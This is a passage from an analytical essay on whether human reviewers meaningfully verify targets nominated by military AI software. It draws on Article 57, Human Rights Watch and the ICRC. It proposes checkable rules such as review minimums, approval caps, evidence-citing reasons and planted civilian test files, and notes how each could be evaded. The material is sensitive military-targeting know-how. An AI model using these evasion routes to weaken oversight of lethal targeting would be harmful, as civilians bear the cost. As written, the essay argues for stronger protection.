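None of these experiments covers a reviewer whose superiors told her to check for a male voice and move on. She may have no automation bias and simply be following orders. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if standing procedures direct staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, senior officers are at fault. They cite scholars, including the lawyers Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, who warn that badly integrated software could turn operators into passive recipients of its output. Legal scholars also worry that commanders who rely on such tools for years will lose the ability to assess a target without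 them. An experiment that took most cadets about 12 minutes is too short to test for that long-term effect.

### Time pressure of an army's own making

An army might accept all this and reply that it has no time to check more. Human Rights Watch rejects that excuse when the army created the shortage of time itself. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Article 57 requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target.
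2. Feasible precautions are those that are practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. (The definition comes from a 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.)
3. Time pressure that an army created by choosing a faster method of attack is not a circumstance that excuses it.

An army that nominates targets faster than it can verify them breaks the law if it skips checks that a slower pace would have allowed.

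The dispute is mainly about premise 3. Human Rights Watch does not cite a treaty provision or judgment that expressly states it, but the duty to verify would have little effect without something like it. A commander could set any pace she liked and then use that pace as an excuse for not verifying, so the duty would bind only armies that had chosen to go slowly. Similarly, a surgeon who books 40 operations for one day cannot use lack of time as an excuse for not reading the patients' charts.

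The obvious reply is that premise 2 refers to all the circumstances, including the tempo of a campaign. Attackers usually choose when to attack, so most time pressure in war is partly their own doing, but the threat they face can still be the reason for the hurry. For example, an air force might choose to strike several hundred missile launchers in one night because any that survive will fire in the morning. Human Rights Watch itself accepts that feasibility depends on context and operational constraints, and says only that the concept is "not infinitely elastic".

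One way to reconcile the two positions is to ask what the army would lose by waiting to check this particular target. If the target is a launcher about to fire, waiting may allow it to destroy a city block. For most names on the model's list, the army would probably lose nothing by waiting ten minutes, and having thousands more names in the queue is not a military reason to hurry. The army could still handle the few urgent cases faster.

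A commander might answer that the queue does matter, because killing more fighters each day will end the war sooner. That is a legally relevant military consideration. But 50 reviewers could spend ten minutes on each name and finish the list in about two weeks. The commander would have to explain why she could not find 50 reviewers or why two weeks was too long, and the software's speed would not explain either.

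Practice may also change what seems feasible. Lawyers often judge precautions by what a reasonable commander would have done, and if several armies approve names in 20 seconds, that may start to look reasonable. Human Rights Watch fears that this will gradually weaken the protection of civilians, and wants states to set out in their doctrine how they will maintain it. It also cites a 2024 essay by Bo and Dorsey on how the drive for speed harms civilians. Protection could also weaken within a single campaign, because the level of civilian harm that commanders accept in one round of targeting can become the starting point for the next.

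### Rules that an inspector could check

Neither the ICRC nor Human Rights Watch has specified how long an adequate review should take. Some legal scholars come closer by proposing fixed points at which a human must decide and timelines that depend on the operation's risk. *Responsible by Design* (2025), from GC REAIM, a commission launched by the Dutch government, calls for "informed human decisions" and for developers to build in legal compliance from the start. To prove it was following any of these proposals, an army would need rules that an outsider could check.

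The simplest requirement would be a minimum review time. The software could keep the approval button inactive for ten minutes, which would enforce tactical patience rather than leave it as something to consider. But a reviewer could open ten files at once or do something else while the timer ran. An army would also need different minimums for urgent and planned attacks.

A cap on approvals per reviewer would have almost the same effect as a ten-minute minimum for each file. In an eight-hour shift, a reviewer can approve 1,440 files at 20 seconds each, or 48 at ten minutes each. A cap of 48 is better than a ten-minute minimum because she can settle an easy case in two minutes and spend half an hour on a hard one. The closest existing proposal is the demand by Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch that speed and scale stay within users' cognitive capacities. An army could evade a cap by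 letting reviewers share logins, by counting a house with six men in it as one target, or by using clerks who have never handled intelligence as reviewers. A reviewer could also still approve all 48 files at 20 seconds each, which would take 16 minutes.

Written reasons would show more about what the reviewer did. Human Rights Watch's call for traceability gives some support for this, though it is about systems and not specifically about reviewers. Under a general duty to give reasons, reviewers would soon paste the same sentence into every file or have a language model write a paragraph. It would be better to require her to name at least one piece of evidence that the system had not used, and say where to find it. An auditor could then check whether the source supports her. She should have to do this when she approves a target, given what the annotation experiment found about extra effort.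 She could still lie, but she would be signing a false record that a prosecutor might later read.

Too many compulsory steps could backfire. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people who oversee a delivery drone, describes a dilemma in which restricting what overseers can do may make a system safer but also undermine the moral responsibility that was the reason for having them. A reviewer who has to fill in a dozen boxes might come to feel responsible for completing the form rather than for what happens to the man being targeted.

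Monitoring rejection rates needs no extra work from the reviewer. The ICRC already wants after-action reviews to examine how users responded to a system's output, and a count of rejections would fit there. But the number would be useless as a target. If a commander announces that she expects reviewers to reject 10% of nominations, they will reject that many, and the software can nominate the same people again the next day.

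The share of planted errors that reviewers catch would be harder to fake. The army would mix files on people it knows to be civilians into the daily list without telling reviewers which ones they were. A separate system would remove those files before anyone could act on an approval. Airport security services similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. The ICRC does not suggest planting errors in live work, perhaps because failing to remove a file could get a civilian killed.

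At the model's pace, a reviewer might see 20 planted files among the 1,440 in a shift. The army would have to choose them honestly, because if it planted only files on women, the reviewer with the phone recordings would catch every one.
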